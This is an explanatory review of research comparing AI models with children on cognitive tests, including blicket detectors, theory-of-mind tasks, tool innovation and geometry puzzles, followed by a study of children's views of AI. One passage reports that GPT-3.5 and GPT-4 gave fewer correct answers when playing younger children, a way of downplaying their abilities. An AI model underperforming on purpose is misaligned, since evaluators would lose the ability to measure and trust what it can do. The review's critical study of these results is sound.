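Alderete and colleagues also changed the rule partway through, without warning. Under a difficult new rule that required three of five objects, the model was right in 22 of the 30 trials in which it kept testing after the change. In all eight failures it identified all five objects as blickets. Giving it a fixed plan of exploring, combining, reflecting and verifying raised its success rate in such trials from 73% to 94%.

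The 2022 results for GPT-3 and PaLM are thus a poor guide to what language models can do. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better still. Some of the progress could come from familiarity, since psychologists have written about blickets for 25 years and the models were presumably trained on that work. Renaming the objects reduces this effect only a little if the model recognises the structure of the puzzle. In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) considers most classic child tasks trivial for leading models when they are presented in words.

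*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller, open models on a harder version of the task, with up to eight objects and a third kind of rule. Their success rates ranged from 11% to 80%. Models that ran tests that should fail if their current guess was right tended to do better than those that looked for confirmation. Prompting one model, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, to try the opposite of its previous test raised its success rate from 57% to 86%.

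*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a more demanding task without blickets. It traced 94.5% of the errors made by 13 models to their choice of experiments rather than to their reasoning afterwards. Choosing what to test now looks like the harder part of the problem. Kosoy studied how children do this but did not ask GPT-3 or PaLM to do it.

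## What happens when AI models take children's tests, and what do children make of AI?

The blicket detector is one of many tests that psychologists have devised for children too young to explain what they know. In 2023 Kosoy, Gopnik and three colleagues adapted twelve such tests for LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation. They argue in *Comparing Machines and Children* that these tests suit language models for much the same reasons that they suit children.

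A child may answer correctly by repeating what an adult said or by picking whatever seems familiar. Psychologists guard against this by using unfamiliar objects and invented words, so that past experience doesn't help, and by asking control questions to check whether the child followed the story. These precautions also make sense when testing a program trained on a vast amount of text, because fluent conversation is poor evidence of what a child or a model understands.

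LaMDA's training text included the tests. In pilot runs it cited the original papers, so the researchers changed the names, objects and colours. The Sally-Anne task, in which one character moves another's toy without her knowing, became the Rose-Eliza task, and blickets became "zerpdas". The researchers considered it an advantage that Google had fine-tuned LaMDA without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. That method can merely remove the most obvious mistakes, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned from text.

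They ran each task ten times. Kosoy, Reagan and two coders who were blind to the project scored the answers from 0 to 5. A 5 meant every answer was right, and failing a control question meant an automatic 0.

| Domain | What the tasks tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | Preferring a helper to a hinderer; helping someone who drops something by accident | 4.33 |
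| Perception | Knowing that hidden objects still exist; counting them; recognising people's goals | 2.91 |
| Theory of mind | Working out what someone with less information will believe | 2.86 |
| Causal reasoning | Working out how gears and blicket detectors operate | 1.34 |

LaMDA always preferred the character who helped over the one who got in the way, which was its only perfect score. It also tended to offer help to people who had dropped something, but sometimes did so even when the drop was deliberate, whereas children distinguish between dropping something by accident and on purpose.

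In the causal tasks, LaMDA scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another but 2.02 when two gears had to push against each other. Children in the original study accepted the unusual arrangement as readily as the common one. On the detector tasks, LaMDA never scored above 1.12, and it once identified a zerpda as a bright blue wig.

Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the core of social and moral understanding may be available in language, while knowledge of objects and causes may require exploring the world. The results for social tasks fit this account, since people write a great deal about how good it is to be helpful. But the gap between domains is less clear than the averages suggest. Kosoy and colleagues describe LaMDA's theory of mind as at chance, although the scoring scale has no defined chance level. They call a score of 3.74 on the Sally-Anne task "at chance" but a lower score, 3.62 on one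 of the helping tasks, "above chance".

Four of the six theory-of-mind scores also come from variations that the psychologist Tomer Ullman had used to expose weaknesses in language models. The other two, from standard tests, average 3.70, not far below the score for the social domain, which includes only two experiments.

The researchers used published results instead of testing children, and some tasks changed a lot when they were put into writing. Five-month-olds look longer at a wrong outcome, which shows that they can keep track of hidden objects, whereas LaMDA had to say how many birds were behind a curtain. A model could fail the written version because it has trouble with the description rather than because it lacks physical experience.

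The scores are now out of date. Later language models have solved blicket puzzles presented entirely in words, so the task can't require physical exploration. A model's answers may also depend on the character it is playing. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in false-belief tasks, and the models gave more correct answers when playing older children. A childlike score therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a child's stage of development.

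### Imitation versus innovation

Kosoy, Gopnik and Eunice Yiu, another psychologist at Berkeley, developed the contrast between language and exploration into a general argument. They released it as a preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, in May 2023 and published a revised version in a journal that October.

They think it is better to see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library, which gives people access to what others have already found out. They object to treating it as an individual agent and asking how intelligent it is. Human culture depends on imitation, which passes knowledge on so that each person doesn't have to discover everything afresh, and on innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Children do both, but the researchers think training a model to predict text equips it only for imitation.

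In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik connect this to how learners find out what is true. A child can test a theory about a machine and find it wrong, but a language model's basic training doesn't check its sentences against the world. The researchers dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it implies that the model could otherwise tell true from false.

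They accept that imitation involves some generalising. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. They call this interpolation, or generalising within what is already known, and contrast it with extrapolation, which goes beyond what is already known.

Their main new evidence was a test of tool use. Participants had to choose a substitute for a missing tool, such as something to draw a circle with when they had no compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with a compass but which doesn't help draw a circle; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove. In the imitation part, participants saw the same objects and chose the one that went best with the compass. The expected answer was the ruler.

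The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. They gave each model every problem six times, once for each possible order of the options.

| Participants | Chose the associated object | Chose the useful substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
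| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at finding a substitute than at finding the associated object. When looking for a substitute, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, was right less often than the third of the time expected from random guessing, probably because the association between rulers and compasses led it to a wrong answer.

GPT-4's result makes the case much less convincing. It scored about 9 percentage points below the children, a gap that could be due to chance, given standard errors of about 4 points for the model and 3 for the children. Here Yiu and colleagues compare GPT-4 with adults, who were well ahead, even though the paper's title is about children. The preprint had no GPT-4 results and described the models as "much less capable" than both adults and children. The journal version, published five months later, called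 them only "less capable than humans".

In the preprint, Yiu and colleagues also asked the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw people solving such problems. They found that it drew familiar tools in use reasonably well but couldn't show how an unconventional one would do the job, though they gave examples rather than scores. The other main evidence was the blicket work, in which the language models of the time did poorly.

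### Does the argument still hold?

The paper makes a claim about how models learn and another about what they can produce, and the two have fared differently.

Children learn very differently from language models, and critics of LLMs as models of the mind make a similar point. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that the models' use of language resembles people's only superficially and works in a different way. Even *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, which considers whether an LLM could be a good model of how adults understand language, does not claim that one could be a good model of how children learn.

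This difference also limits what researchers can learn about children from LLMs. Yiu and colleagues hoped to use the models to find out which abilities a learner can acquire from culture alone. If a model learns grammar from text, then text is enough for some learner that has an enormous amount of it, but a child hears far less language and may need something else.

Later results count against the claim about output. By 2026 Yiu and Gopnik had themselves co-written a study in which GPT-5 solved blicket puzzles more often than adults did. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models had no existing proof to pass on, so they produced new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

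The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation can't support a claim about what machines are unable to do unless there is a way to tell the two apart before seeing who succeeded. If a new proof counts as interpolation because it recombines known techniques, then so does a child's tracing of a teapot, which combines the familiar facts that teapots have round bases and that tracing copies an outline.

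The better defence is that the models have changed. Yiu and colleagues were writing about systems trained mostly to predict text, and they accepted that some RL systems come closer to seeking truth. Developers now also use RL to train leading language models on problems with checkable answers, so the models can learn from wrong answers. Recent successes are therefore compatible with the paper's more careful conclusion, that machines "may need more than large-scale language and image data". But they suggest that, at least in mathematics, the addition needn't be the experience children get from handling objects. Everyday physical problems are a fairer test of whether such experience matters.

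### Geometry without textbooks

In her two 2025 papers with Google DeepMind researchers, Kosoy turned to vision-language models (VLMs). ML Anthology's *Kosoy, Eliza* lists both as short workshop papers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

In one study, Kosoy and colleagues tested whether VLMs grasp simple geometry by sight. They used a set of puzzles from a 2006 study by Stanislas Dehaene, Spelke and others rather than ordinary geometry problems, which also require reading labels, knowing mathematical terms and reasoning in several steps, so a wrong answer could have many causes. Each puzzle has six pictures, five of which share a property, such as symmetry or parallel lines, and the task is to find the one that doesn't.

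The 2006 study had tested the Munduruku, an indigenous group in the Amazon, including adults without formal education. Kosoy and her co-authors reused those results and recruited 15 adults in the United States. Their main model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did each puzzle twenty times, with the pictures in a different order each time. All three did much better than the one in six expected from guessing. The US adults did best overall, followed by the Munduruku, and Gemini had the lowest score on most puzzles.

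Some of the puzzles show shapes at different angles, so people may have to rotate them mentally to compare them. The researchers made new versions in which all six pictures had the same orientation. This made little difference to the US adults, but Gemini's performance varied widely. It did nearly as well as people when the shapes were at 90 degrees, worse at other fixed angles, and worst when the angles were mixed. The Munduruku had scored about 60% on the mixed versions.

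The paper attributes the gap to VLMs learning geometry from textbook figures, which usually have a standard orientation, while people also learn it by moving around and handling things. That may be part of the explanation, but a lack of mental rotation can't explain all of the results. Gemini did better at one angle than at others even when all six pictures had the same orientation and no rotation was needed. It seems to have had trouble with unfamiliar orientations themselves.

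The comparison has other weaknesses. The US adults first did two practice puzzles with feedback, while Gemini received only a written instruction. The researchers also acknowledge that these puzzles have no definitively correct answer, because every picture is unique in some way. Gemini may sometimes have detected the symmetry but chosen by another feature. The comparison also included no children, whose results could have helped to show how much of the adults' success comes from school.

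Newer work points to a different possible cause. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that VLMs are poor at judging the slant of a surface from its texture, even though the parts of the model that process the image contain the necessary information. In one analysis, researchers could recover the geometry almost perfectly from a model's middle layers (R² above 0.9, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all from its last layer (below 0.07). If the same is true of the odd-one-out puzzles, the models fail partly because they don't turn the information they contain into the right answer, and more physical experience might not fix that.

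Models other than Gemini 1.5 also had this weakness. *VisOnlyQA* (2024) covers 23 such models, including the later Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and according to its title they "still struggle" to perceive geometric information.

### A red cube, or a cube that is red

The other paper is about inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow both. If someone points to a green cube and calls it a "dax", the word could refer to green things or to cubes. People usually go by shape, even from a very young age. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested whether VLMs do the same, and whether it matters if they see the object or read about it.

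They photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours, and gave Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model three tasks:

- After three examples of a category, all with the same shape and colour, the model judged whether a new object that matched only one of these features belonged to it.
- After learning that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", the model named a yellow cube or a green sphere.
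- Given a set in which one object had a unique shape and another a unique colour, the model chose the odd one out.

Shape bias was the share of choices based on shape minus the share based on colour. The models favoured shape overall, usually more strongly with photographs than with text descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, however, Claude's shape bias was stronger with text. GPT-4o's was too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

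The models also gave more weight to shape when the description mentioned it first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people talk. Unlike a photograph, which shows everything, a speaker selects what to mention, so a listener may reasonably assume that whatever comes first matters most.

Word order may also explain some of the difference between images and text. The main comparison used ordinary phrases such as "a red cube", which put the colour first and probably steered the models away from shape. A fairer test would compare the photographs with descriptions in both orders. The study had no human group, so it can't show whether people would shift in the same way, though a child tested with words instead of blocks might.

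### What children think of ChatGPT and DALL-E

Kosoy has also studied how children think about AI. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models*, Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues (2024) asked children aged 5 to 12 about AI and let them use ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The abstract mentions over 40 children, but the methods section describes 18 in the first study and 20 in the second, of whom 15 completed it. All came from children's museums in the San Francisco Bay Area, where families may know more about AI than most.

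In the first study, only 3 of the 18 children said they knew what AI was, although 8 said they had played with it. Fifteen called it friendly rather than scary, and 13 said it was not a person. Fifteen thought it couldn't feel hunger, pain or tickles. They were more divided on its mental abilities, with 9 thinking it could think for itself and 11 that it could tell good from bad.

An adult typed in the children's requests and checked the pictures before showing them. Some children asked ChatGPT about itself, with questions such as "Are you lying?" and "Do you like yourself?" Requests to DALL-E included "peanut butter pants". The researchers classified 63% of the ChatGPT requests as about real things within the child's reach, compared with 38% for DALL-E. They conclude that image generators could encourage imagination. The instructions may explain much of the difference, though, because the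 children were told to ask ChatGPT a question but to have DALL-E draw anything they wanted.

Ten children preferred DALL-E and four preferred ChatGPT. The paper reports that this preference was independent of age, but its figures are inconsistent. The average age was 9.16 for the children who preferred DALL-E and 7.84 for those who preferred ChatGPT. For all eighteen children to average 7.7, as the paper reports, the other four would have to average about 4, which is below the study's minimum age.

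In the second study, children answered the questions before and after using the programs. The share who thought AI could get upset fell from 60% to 33%, and the share who chose "friendly" over "scary" rose from 67% to 85%. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average scariness rating fell from 2.1 to 1.6. But the average friendliness rating also fell slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9, so the results don't clearly show that the children came to like AI more.

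Some children skipped the later questions, so small changes in the percentages are meaningless. For example, the share who thought AI could feel pain rose from 13% to 17%, which would match two children out of 15 and then two out of 12. No comparison group spent the time doing something else, so the children may have become less wary because they had relaxed. It is plausible that they came to find AI less scary, but confirming this needs a larger study, which the researchers planned.

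Averages across such a wide age range can also hide differences between younger and older children. The University of Warwick's *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, a summary of later research, reports that younger children tend to see AI as inherently intelligent, while older ones begin to recognise that it finds patterns. Contact with AI doesn't always improve children's opinion of it. When University of Washington researchers gave AI toys to children aged 6 to 11, the toys often couldn't handle complex questions, and the children started calling them "ugly" and "evil".

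Kosoy and colleagues hoped their findings would help people design better tools for children, but the paper makes no detailed recommendations. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) gives more specific advice. It recommends teaching children about AI early, keeping the tools focused on tasks, and requiring safeguards where children use them for companionship or mental health. Kosoy, Reagan and Jeong also wrote a magazine feature, "Adventures in AI Wonderland: How Children Are Shaping the Future of AI", which appeared in Interactions in 2024.

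Kosoy's listed publications include none on AI safety, risk or regulation, and no public statement by her on those subjects has come to light.
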